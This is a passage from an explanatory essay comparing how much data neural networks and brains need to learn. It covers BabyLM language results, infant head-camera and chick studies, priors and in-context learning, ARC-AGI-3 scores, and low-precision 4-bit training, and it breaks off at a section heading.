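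BLiMP is also poor at distinguishing between good models. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some networks trained on at most 100 million words scored about as well on it as a version of Llama, Meta's language model, with 70 billion weights. But the small networks did worse than people and the larger model on GLUE, a set of tests of reading and inference, so their BLiMP scores don't show that they know as much English. In another study from the same workshop, networks trained on 100 million words did much worse than children at judging whether a speaker was being suitably informative, truthful and relevant.

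The organizers also found that networks trained on so little text did not reliably show in-context learning. They cite earlier work in which the circuits that support it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. This weakens Hinton's comparison with the MIT undergraduate, because before a language model can learn from a few examples, it seems to need far more text than the student ever had.

The 2025 round drew 32 models, and none of the winners replaced backpropagation. In the Strict track, the prize for language tasks went to a diffusion model that averaged 58.4, below the 63.0 scored by the best version of GPT-BERT, which the organizers had retrained under the new rules as a baseline. The winner of the Strict-Small track hid hard-to-predict tokens more often than easy ones, and scored 58.3 against 57.3 for the best baseline. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by presenting easy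 text before hard text, but changes to the training objective or the architecture worked better.

The organizers have not yet published findings for 2026, since ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* schedules the event for later this month in Budapest. The public leaderboard shows only small advances. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that an entry from their own automated research system led Strict-Small as of 8 September. It averaged 42.25 over nine measures, compared with 41.80 for the best entry from another team. The ten models they list scored from 67 to 73 on BLiMP and from 36 to 41 on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would get 37.5.

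In the Strict track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports a score of 59.5 percent on EWoK, a test of elementary knowledge about the world. That was the highest score at the time, but not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75 percent as the best English score in May on BLiMP, a test of grammar. Networks with a child's supply of text therefore learn much of the grammar but very little about what the sentences describe, which a child can also learn about by looking and touching.

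Networks in BabyLM have two advantages over children. A child hears each sentence once, while the 2024 winner could reread its text without limit. Since 2025 the organizers have allowed ten passes, so a network in the Strict track can still process a billion words, or 20 times what a five-year-old has heard. Some entrants also benefit indirectly from far more text. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, used a large language model to summarize and translate their training text, and led the new multilingual track with a score 11 points above the baseline. That model had itself learned from an enormous collection of text. The true gap in language is therefore probably wider than the scores show.

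Small networks trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn in different ways. They suggest that children may respond to something the transcripts leave out, such as who is speaking to them.

### Video from infants' head cameras

For a project called SAYCam, three families recorded what their young children saw and heard for about two hours a week over roughly two years. *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) reports 194 hours of footage from one child, known as S.

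Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of this footage and transcripts of what people said to S, and reported the results in *Science* in 2024. The network learned to match video frames with words spoken at about the same time, without being told which object a word referred to. When the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four pictures from S's surroundings, it chose the right picture about 62 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. In *A Camera-Wearing Baby Taught an AI to Learn Words*, a press report on the work, Vong contrasts the vast amount of text used to train models like GPT-4 with the much smaller amount that people learn from.

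Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake (2024) trained networks on about 200 hours of S's video, without language or labels. Across a range of visual tests, the best of them averaged 70 percent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs.

Both results came mainly from one child. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get about seven times as much training data and repeated the word-learning study for all three children. Networks trained on each child's recordings again learned to link words with objects. This answers the worry that S's home was unusually easy to learn from, though three families are still a small sample.

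BabyView, a newer project with better cameras, is much larger. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) used 863 hours of its video to train two standard kinds of model, one that matches pictures with text and one that generates text about pictures. It describes how robust and general word learning from infant video can be as an open question. *Assessing the alignment between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025) examined 325 hours from the families of 19 children and found that people seldom name an object while the child can see it, compared with how often captions name objects in the pictures engineers normally use. This makes an infant's data harder to learn from. The networks also have to learn from software transcripts with an error rate of about 35 percent, which the infant does not.

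These studies give networks the same viewpoint and kind of experience as a child, but much less of it. S's 194 hours are only about 1 percent of the waking hours in LeCun's calculation, and the whole BabyView collection comes to about 5 percent of one four-year-old's, though a network can go through its video many times. Vong and colleagues' network shows that backpropagation can learn some first words from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of language. But they didn't have S's own answers on their picture test, so we can't tell whether S learned those words faster than the network.

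### Chicks and networks in the same surroundings

Experiments on chicks can control experience much more strictly. Chicks can walk on their first day and need no parent, so Justin Wood and colleagues can raise them from hatching in a chamber where the only object is a virtual one on a screen. A chick becomes attached to this object, or imprints on it. The researchers later show the chick the same object from new angles, next to an unfamiliar object, and record which one it approaches. According to *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021), chicks learn to recognize an object from different angles after seeing a single object from a limited range of angles.

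In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), researchers built the chamber in a video game engine, moved a virtual agent through it and trained networks on images of the agent's view. With visual input similar to the chicks', the networks could recognize the object from new angles too. In this task at least, they did not need more data than the animals.

This is the best-matched comparison in vision, and it contradicts the usual claim that networks need thousands or millions of pictures. The networks still had some help, because the researchers tested what they had learned by training a simple classifier on their outputs with labelled images, whereas a chick has to recognize the object and walk towards it without any labels. The chick had the advantage of hatching with a brain already shaped by evolution.

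*A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) removed the first of these differences by making the networks act. The researchers placed reinforcement learning agents in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers, with four white walls and one object. The agents generated their own rewards (intrinsic motivation), because no one rewards a chick for imprinting. They imprinted and recognized the object far less reliably than the chicks did. Although all the agents had the same architecture and surroundings, only some succeeded, and many developed other behaviour.

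The difference between the two studies suggests that learning what to do is harder than learning what an object looks like. The difference could come from the chick's inborn tendency to approach the first conspicuous object it sees, which the agents lacked. If so, a better reward would help the agents more than a different learning rule.

### Neurons in a dish

Khajehnejad, Razi and Habibollahi (2024), in *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, studied living neurons outside an animal. Their system, DishBrain, connects a layer of these neurons to a simplified version of the video game Pong through a grid of electrodes. Electrical pulses signal the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' firing moves the paddle. The cells receive a predictable pulse after a hit and an unpredictable one after a miss.

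The researchers compared these cultures with three deep reinforcement learning methods, DQN, A2C and PPO, and limited the programs to as much play as the cultures could fit into the same period. The cultures improved faster and did better on several measures of play. This remained true when the researchers gave the programs different kinds of input, including simpler ones, so the difficulty of interpreting a complicated screen doesn't fully explain the result.

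A dish of neurons has no childhood and no cortex with its normal layers, so its advantage over the three methods is hard to attribute to earlier learning. That gives the brain's learning rule some support. But engineers designed all three methods for long training runs, and one of them, DQN, is the deep Q-network that needed so much practice at Atari games. EfficientZero or BBF would have been a stronger comparison. An advantage in the first few minutes over methods that start slowly also doesn't show which would play better after a day.

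Even the amount of experience is hard to match here. An agent receives a series of numbers and a score, while living cells respond continuously to pulses and to one another. If both play for the same amount of time, they encounter about as many balls, but they may not get the same amount of information from each one.

### Choosing what to look at

When inputs are roughly matched, the clearest gap is in language, especially in rarer constructions and sentence meaning. In vision, the chick studies found that networks had enough data to learn the one task tested, and the head-camera studies can't measure a gap. In action, chicks learned more reliably than artificial agents, though the Atari results show that this kind of gap can shrink a great deal without a new learning rule.

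One could object that comparing children with networks trained on recordings is unfair to the networks, or omits something essential, because a child decides what to look at. Technology Networks' *Toddlers Still Learn Language Faster Than AI* reports a theory by Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and colleagues that active engagement with the world helps explain why children learn language so well. A child can pick up a cup, turn it round and hold it out to a parent, who names it. A network trained on the video gets the same pictures but can't influence what the video shows.

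Head-camera video preserves some of the child's choices. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80 percent of infants' gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the picture. With the camera used in that study, that circle covers a little under half the frame, so the video shows roughly where the child was looking but often not at which object. The paper also proposes that infants generalize well from few examples because they repeatedly see the same few objects from many views, a pattern the video preserves too.

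Choosing the examples could still help a learner a great deal. In the earlier taxi example, every ride took one minute per kilometre, so gradient descent split the fare equally between distance and time and predicted the wrong fare for a traffic jam. No number of extra rides at that speed would have corrected the error. A learner that can choose its rides could take one 5 km trip in heavy traffic. If that trip takes 15 minutes and costs 15 euros, only one pair of weights fits all the data, 3 for distance and 0 for time, and the same gradient descent will find it.

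So far, interaction hasn't helped small language models nearly as much. In 2025, BabyLM allowed networks to learn from a larger model's feedback on their writing. The winner trained on scores for its stories and averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, while GPT-BERT, which trained only on text, scored 63.0. This doesn't refute Rowland and colleagues, because feedback from another program is a poor substitute for feedback from a parent who can see what the child is pointing at. If active choice turns out to explain much of the human advantage, engineers could give a network control of a camera and still train it by backpropagation.

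## Whether prior knowledge explains fast human learning

A child who picks up an unfamiliar cup already expects it to be solid, to fall if dropped and to have another side. Hinton thinks such prior knowledge explains why people can learn from so little. He told the CBMM panel that Bayes had the idea long ago, and that there is no reason a digital system can't have an equally rich prior. If he is right, people should learn much more slowly when a task makes their prior useless, and machines should learn quickly once training gives them a good prior.

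### How many examples a prior is worth

Suppose taxi companies charge different rates per kilometre, averaging 3 euros with a typical spread of 50 cents. A customer pays 4 euros for a 1 km ride with a new company, but traffic and tips also shift each fare by about 50 cents. Someone who knows nothing about taxis would estimate the rate at 4 euros per kilometre. Someone who knows the usual rates can use Bayes's theorem to combine that prior knowledge with the new fare, weighting each by its precision. If both are normally distributed, they are equally precise here, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 3.50 euros per kilometre.

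The prior is therefore equivalent to exactly one extra ride. Precision falls with the square of the spread, so if the companies' rates differed by only 5 cents, the prior would be equivalent to 100 rides. A customer who knew the rates were that close could seem to learn unusually fast while using the same arithmetic as everyone else.

But the narrow prior helps only if the new company resembles the old ones. If it charges 6 euros, the customer will still estimate the rate at about 4.50 after 100 rides.

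### How slow training produces a fast learner

In-context learning lets a language model apply prior knowledge to a new task without changing its weights. In an example from MIT News, a user types several sentences labelled positive or negative, then asks the model to label a new one.

Gradient descent could produce this ability in a network trained on rides from thousands of taxi companies. Each input lists the distances and fares of a few rides with one company, then the distance of another ride, and the loss measures the error in the predicted fare. Memorizing fares won't reduce this loss much, because the next company charges a different rate. The network has to develop weights that compute the rate from the rides in the input. Even if the weights are then frozen, a network given a 5 km ride for 15 euros can price a 2 km ride at 6 euros for a company it has never encountered. The rate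 of 3 euros per km exists only in the temporary activity of the network's units.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) tested this on similar problems in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* by training transformers to continue series of examples from simple linear functions. The transformers' predictions closely matched those of standard statistical methods and, in large enough networks, approached the best Bayesian answer. So gradient training had produced a second learning procedure inside the network, one that needed only a few examples.

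*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter, Hassabis and colleagues, 2019) argued that fast learning generally depends on slow learning of this kind. According to the paper, early game-playing networks needed so much experience for two reasons. Each weight change had to be small, because a large one would damage earlier learning. The networks also had weak priors, so they needed a lot of data to rule out wrong solutions. Training on many related tasks addresses both problems. For example, a network trained on thousands of pairs of slot machines can try out a new pair and settle on the better machine without changing its weights.

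Monkeys can learn to learn in a similar way. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow gave them hundreds of problems, each with two unfamiliar objects, one of which always had food under it. They learned the early problems slowly, but by the end they usually needed one try, because they had learned to stay with an object that had food and switch if it had none. Evolution can't explain this improvement, since the same monkeys were slow at the start, and the improvement doesn't require any change in how their synapses worked.

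### What the genome can pass on

People also inherit some of their prior knowledge. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that animals owe much of their behaviour to their genomes rather than to clever learning. Spiders are ready to hunt when they hatch, and a foal can walk within hours of birth. Zador therefore thinks training an artificial network corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined. This view supports Hinton's objection to comparing an adult with an untrained network.

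But the genome is too small to list the brain's connections. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four kinds and so holds at most 2 bits, for a total of 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where 10^14 synapses connect would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Even one bit per synapse would be about 17,000 times too much.

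The genome can get around this limit with rules that apply many times. For example, a rule that connects each cell to nine cells in the layer below, always with the same nine strengths, takes little more than nine numbers to specify, but it sets nine million connections when applied at a million positions. Shuvaev, Lachi, Koulakov and Zador (2024) tested a similar idea in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They compressed the weights of trained networks by several orders of magnitude and used the compressed description to build new networks. Some of the new networks, without any training of their own, performed almost as well as the originals.

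Evolution can also pass on learning objectives. A newborn that prefers to look at faces soon sees many of them, even if its genome contains very little about what faces look like. A chick's tendency to imprint works the same way.

The genome cannot, however, pass on facts learned during life. A child has to learn the capital of France no matter how many of its ancestors knew it. Such facts depend on the strengths of particular synapses in one brain. The genome is too small to list those synapses, and it has no way to record what they store.

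Zador's argument shows that inherited priors matter, but it can't show that they account for the whole human advantage, because the brain may also have a better learning rule. A learning rule can be very short, so a small genome could pass it on, and evolution has had as long to improve the rule as to improve the wiring.

### Skills too recent to have evolved

Recent skills such as mathematics and coding, Sutskever's examples, may still draw on older abilities, as reading seems to. In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen argued that people learn to read by adapting a patch of visual cortex that already recognizes shapes. People also invented writing systems and programming languages for other people to learn, so it isn't surprising that these suit a human prior.

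A more direct test of Hinton's explanation is to take away people's prior knowledge and see how fast they learn. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) made a simple game with ladders, a key and spikes, then disguised its objects without changing the rules or layout. Some versions showed where the objects were but not what they did, while others hid the objects altogether with random textures. People finished the original in about two minutes but needed more than 20 for some of the disguised versions. Hiding what the objects did slowed players less than making it hard to tell what was an object.

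The players had the same brains and learning rules in every version, so a large part of their speed must have come from the prior. We can't tell from the experiment how a network would compare with a person if neither had a useful prior. Such a comparison is hard to arrange with adults, because even a player who can't recognize anything on the screen knows that games have goals and that dying is usually bad.

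### Mice in a maze

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang, Perona and Meister (2021) let thirsty mice explore a dark maze overnight, a task much closer to their natural lives. Every path forked six times and ended in one of 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water. After only about ten rewards, the mice could run to the water without a wrong turn, a choice that the researchers estimated at about 10 bits.

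Mice in the maze learned about one bit per reward. In a typical laboratory task, where a mouse has to learn which of two responses earns a drink, the researchers estimate that the rate is about 1,000 times lower. Mice did both tasks, so a difference between brains and computers can't explain the gap. The most likely explanation is that a maze suits an animal that lives in tunnels, but nothing in a mouse's past has prepared it for an arbitrary link between a signal and a response.

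The two tasks may rely on different parts of the brain, which may have different learning rules. Counting only rewards also understates the mice's experience, because a mouse in the maze made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour and could learn the layout from all of them. A fair comparison with a machine would have to count every turn, including those that earned no reward.

### New objects with ready-made vision

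In *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked how complicated a learning rule has to be if the learner can already see well. They collected about 371,000 responses from people learning to identify unfamiliar 3D objects and compared these responses with those of 2,408 models. Each model learned by a simple rule, and only in a single layer on top of fixed visual features, so no error signal had to travel back through the network.

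The models that used features from the deeper layers of image-recognition networks learned in ways surprisingly similar to people. A simple learning rule was enough to explain much of the repeatable human behaviour. None of the models explained all of it, so people may also learn new objects in ways the models don't capture.

This supports Hinton's explanation and makes quick adult learning weaker evidence that the brain has a better learning rule. It doesn't show how people acquire the features. Engineers typically obtained them by using backpropagation to train networks on more than a million photographs, while a child gets them from some mixture of inherited wiring and years of visual experience.

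### Games without instructions

The most extensive recent comparison of people and pretrained models on new tasks uses a set of small video games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players see a grid of coloured cells and get no instructions, so they have to work out even the goal. The foundation, a non-profit that tests how AI systems cope with unfamiliar problems, kept words, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games. It assumed only that players understand objects, basic geometry, simple physics and the idea that some things pursue goals.

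The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept it only if at least two finished every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If the baseline is 10 and a model takes 20, the model gets (10/20)², or 25 percent. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, when it would get 4 percent. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience a model needs but not how much computation it uses.

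Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first supplies 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and fails the fifth gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47 percent. A level can earn slightly more than full credit, but efficient early levels can't make up for ones the model never finishes. (The explanation sets the maximum at 115 percent, though the printed formula would allow 132.)

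A score of 100 percent is a high standard because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48 percent on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

The best of the first models tested scored 0.50 percent on the private games. Matching people on only the first level of a five-level game would have earned nearly 7 percent. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 scored only 0.43 and 0.18 percent. All these models had vast knowledge from text, so that knowledge was clearly not enough to do well. Hinton's 2023 claim about the student and the language model would have failed badly on this test more than two years later.

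Scores then rose very quickly, but ARC Prize now uses two harnesses (the software that connects a model to the game), so their results need separate columns.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

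The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets the model keep only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses tools designed by the model's maker to also preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many people compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, even though the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra.

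The latest scores are higher still. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.46 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and 100.00 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November. The list doesn't specify the harness, but its 99.95 percent for GPT-6 is close to the Provider Adapter result, so the later scores shouldn't be added to the Standard series.

### Why memory made such a difference

OpenAI tested how memory affects GPT-5.6 Sol's performance. ARC Prize's original setup discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later measured an even larger difference with Astra in its own tests.

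The model had the same weights in both of OpenAI's tests, but the tests differed in how much it could keep of what it had worked out during the game. An in-context learner can store what it learns only in its context. This memory seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent under the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort under the Standard harness.

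The Provider Adapter seems the fairer of the two for a comparison with people, because people don't forget their reasoning after every move. With it, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. Hinton's modest claim now understates how well the machines do on this kind of task.

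One reason for caution is that companies may have trained their models on similar games. ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its two earlier puzzle sets, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle from one of those sets, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct code numbers for the colours, although the prompt hadn't explained them. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately unlike the public ones but still belong to the same recognizable genre.

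The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. The model stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with the model having been trained on games of the same type, though he can't tell from them what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results don't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

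The results for smaller models also suggest that skill on one kind of new problem may not carry over to another. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5 and 81.7 percent on the two earlier ARC puzzle sets but 2.55 percent on ARC-AGI-3. The harness may explain some of the gap, but this model was much better at inferring rules from a few fixed examples than at discovering them by acting.

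If the models had practiced on similar games, that would not undermine the claim that priors explain fast learning, but it would mean that their prior was narrower than their scores suggest. They would be like the taxi customer who learns quickly until a company charges 6 euros. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

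### The data behind the prior

Astra's weights don't change when it learns a game during a test. Backpropagation had already trained the network to learn from context, using far more language than any student has encountered. Astra's speed on a new game is good evidence that a machine can have a useful prior, but it does little to show that backpropagation needs less data than the brain to create one.

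Hinton could reasonably reply that the student's prior was also hard to find, since it took hundreds of millions of years of evolution. But the genome passes on at most 6 billion bits of what evolution learned. A model with a trillion weights can start a new task with about 2 trillion bits from training, over 300 times as much. The student has to build the rest of the prior in one childhood.

A fairer test of backpropagation is to give one pretrained model the same new information in its input and, separately, by changing its weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) did this with made-up facts in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, and checked whether the models could draw simple conclusions from them, such as reversing a comparison. Overall, the models generalized more flexibly when the facts were in the input. Generalization from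 the weight changes improved when the researchers first had a model spell out some of the conclusions and added these to the training text, so part of the weakness lay in the training data.

Weight changes can also be fast when the prior is good. In 2024, the best entry on the private version of the first ARC puzzle set scored 53.5 percent with test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights on the few examples that come with each puzzle. Lee and DiCarlo's models also changed weights quickly, though only in one layer. So gradient descent doesn't always need thousands of examples, and it needs far fewer once earlier training has supplied most of the knowledge a task requires.

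A person who learns a game can usually still play it a week later. A language model loses what it learned in context when the conversation ends, unless someone saves its notes or uses them to retrain it. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test retention, because each game ends after it is scored. Sutton's complaint about frozen weights therefore remains unanswered, even though the models now learn the games in fewer moves than people do.

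To show that backpropagation is as data-efficient as the brain, researchers would have to use it to train a fast learner on roughly one childhood's worth of experience. The BabyLM networks are still far from this in language.

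## Whether exact gradients matter

Hinton's first premise is that backpropagation on a digital computer can obtain correct gradients. But the gradients that companies use to train language models contain several kinds of error, some of them deliberate. The errors that training can tolerate show how exact the gradients need to be.

### Each step uses a sample of the data

Engineers want to reduce the average loss over all the training data, but computing its exact gradient would require a pass through all the data before each update to the weights. Instead, they compute the gradient on a random sample, called a batch, update the weights and draw another batch. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a language model with 120 billion weights, gives a batch size of about 25 million tokens out of 25 trillion in total, so each step used about a millionth of the data.

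McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a way to measure the resulting error, which they called the gradient noise scale. It compares how much the gradients of single examples disagree with how large their average is:

noise scale = (variances of the single-example gradients, summed over all weights) ÷ (squared length of the mean gradient)

Suppose a network has two weights. Half of the examples give a gradient of 4 for the first weight and 3 for the second, and the other half give −2 and 1. The mean gradient is (1, 2), and its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5. The first weight's gradients are always 3 away from their mean, so their variance is 9. The second's are always 1 away, so their variance is 1. The noise scale is the sum of the variances divided by the squared length, which is 10/5 = 2.

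The expected squared error of the gradient, relative to its squared length, is the noise scale divided by the batch size. With a batch of one, the error in this example is larger than the gradient, and half of the steps move the first weight the wrong way. With a batch of 200, the squared error is 1 percent of the gradient's squared length, so the typical error is 10 percent of its length.

McCandlish and colleagues also calculated how much this error reduces the improvement from each step. If the loss curves equally in every direction and the engineer chooses the best step size, a step achieves 1/(1 + noise scale/batch size) of the improvement that the exact gradient would give. In the example, a batch of two gives half of that improvement and a batch of 18 gives 90 percent. Doubling the batch to 36 doubles the computation but raises the improvement only to about 95 percent.

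Across eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch ranged from 20 images, for a small network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, to more than 10 million observations, for a system that played the video game Dota 2. It typically grew at least tenfold during training, because the mean gradient shrinks as the network improves while the gradients for individual examples continue to differ.

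Very small batches also make the best use of data. According to McCandlish and colleagues, training at the largest useful batch size takes far fewer steps than training with very small batches, but needs about twice as many examples to reach the same loss. Companies accept this because they can spread a large batch over many chips and finish sooner. A learner with little data and plenty of time would do better with small batches, which give noisier gradients.

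### Errors that average out

Noisy steps work because random errors tend to cancel. Suppose the true gradient for a weight stays at 1, and each estimate is equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. After 100 steps with a step size of 0.01, the true gradient has moved the weight by 1 in the right direction. The random errors have typically moved it by only about 0.3, because their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. But if every estimate were 3 too low, the weight would move by 2 in the wrong direction.

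Sampling produces the harmless kind of error, because the gradient for a batch is exact for that batch and correct on average for the whole dataset. Hinton was worried about error that doesn't average out, such as the error from an analog component that is weaker than its setting at every step. So training on samples doesn't refute his premise. Rounding is a better test because it can produce both kinds of error.

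### Training with four-bit numbers

Engineers used to store each number in a network in 32 bits, and later in 16. Training in 8 bits is now common, and NVIDIA's newest chips can multiply 4-bit numbers four to six times as fast as 16-bit ones. In the company's 4-bit format, NVFP4, a stored number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, which lets the format cover a wider range. If the largest number in a group is 12, the scale factor is 2. A value of 5.2 then becomes 2.6, which rounds to 3 and stands for 6.

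In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA reported training a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens in 4 bits. The model scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for a copy trained in 8 bits. On coding it scored 56.7 percent against the copy's 59.5 percent, a gap that NVIDIA suspects comes from noise in the tests.

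The company then used the format for much larger models, including the 550-billion-weight model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compares several 4-bit recipes at medium scale and combines the best parts of each. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) extends 4-bit numbers to parts of training that the other recipes leave in higher precision.

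| Source | Weights | Training tokens | Excess loss | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | under 1%, then just over 1.5% near the end | 8-bit training |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | under 0.4% on average | short 16-bit continuations |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | under 1.2% | 16-bit training |
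| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | under 0.81% | 16-bit training |
| *Full-Stack FP4* | 3 billion | 64 billion | 0.84% | 16-bit training |

The figure for the largest model is the least certain. At three points in training, NVIDIA switched a copy of the 4-bit model to 16 bits for 74 billion tokens and compared the two. A model trained in 16 bits from the start might have been further ahead.

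These gaps are small, but rounding does reduce data efficiency. NVIDIA also trained a model with 8 billion weights in MXFP4, a cruder 4-bit format, and its loss was about 2.5 percent above that of 16-bit training, compared with 1.5 percent for NVFP4. Closing that gap of about one percentage point took 36 percent more text.

The training recipe also matters a great deal. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports ten ways of training a model with 8 billion weights in 4 bits, with excess loss ranging from 0.87 to 6.53 percent. Larger runs don't seem to make the problem worse. In *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026), the estimated gap to 16-bit training shrank as computation increased but didn't disappear.

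### What has to stay precise

"Four-bit training" is a slightly misleading name, because the chips multiply 4-bit numbers but add up the products in higher precision. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe also keeps about 15 percent of the layers, mostly the last ones, in 16 bits. It stores the main copy of the weights and the accumulated gradients in 32 bits.

The weights need this precision because each step changes them so little. In the usual 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 that receives an update of 0.001 rounds back to 1. A thousand such updates should double the weight, but in 16 bits they would leave it at 1.

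NVIDIA ran into a similar problem while training Nemotron 3 Ultra. After about 8 trillion tokens, the loss began to climb. To save time, the engineers had started adding up the gradients for the output layer in 16 bits instead of 32. An extra task, predicting tokens further ahead, made up only a small fraction of the loss, and its contributions to the gradient were so small that they almost disappeared in the 16-bit sums. The engineers went back to an earlier copy of the model and to 32-bit sums, and training recovered. It became unstable again at around 16 trillion tokens, but this time switching all the numbers to 16 bits didn't help, and NVIDIA never found the cause.

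The last layers are also sensitive. When Agrusa and colleagues put every layer of their 8-billion-weight model in 4 bits, even their best recipe failed after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes took well over 150 billion tokens to settle, and weaker ones often looked better at first, so short experiments can make low precision look safer than it is.

When gradients are rounded, it is most important to avoid consistent errors. Suppose a gradient of 0.3 belongs to a group with a scale factor of 2. Dividing by the scale factor gives 0.15, which rounds to 0 because the nearest available numbers are 0 and 0.5. If this happens at every step, the weight never changes. Stochastic rounding instead rounds up or down at random, with a higher probability for the nearer number. Here it gives 0.5 with a probability of 30 percent and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the scale factor turns the 0.5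 back into a gradient of 1, so the average is 0.3, the same as the original gradient. A single gradient can end up further from its true value than if it were rounded to the nearest number, but the errors average out over many steps.

NVIDIA found stochastic rounding of the gradients essential for its 12-billion-weight model. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), which covers models with up to 7 billion weights, removing stochastic rounding from a different recipe raised the excess loss only from 0.59 to 0.66 percent. A consistent error has more time to add up in a longer run, which could explain the difference. Agrusa and colleagues' largest single improvement came mainly from replacing stochastic rounding with a method that is also right on average but has smaller random errors. They saw no clear benefit from treating the other numbers in the backward pass the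 same way.

Their results also bear on how closely the backward pass must match the forward pass. The backward pass reads each table of weights by column instead of by row, so the numbers fall into different groups and can round differently. When they do, backpropagation computes the gradient of a slightly different network from the one that produced the output. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe avoided this by making square blocks of 256 weights share a scale factor. Agrusa and colleagues improved the loss by going back to smaller groups, which fit the numbers better but make the two passes match only approximately.

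Four-bit rounding also turns many tiny gradients into zeros. By the end of training, 7 percent of Nemotron 3 Super's weights had a gradient of exactly zero. When NVIDIA tried switching the model to 8 bits for the last part of its main training phase, the loss improved but its test scores did not.

### Changing the gradient on purpose

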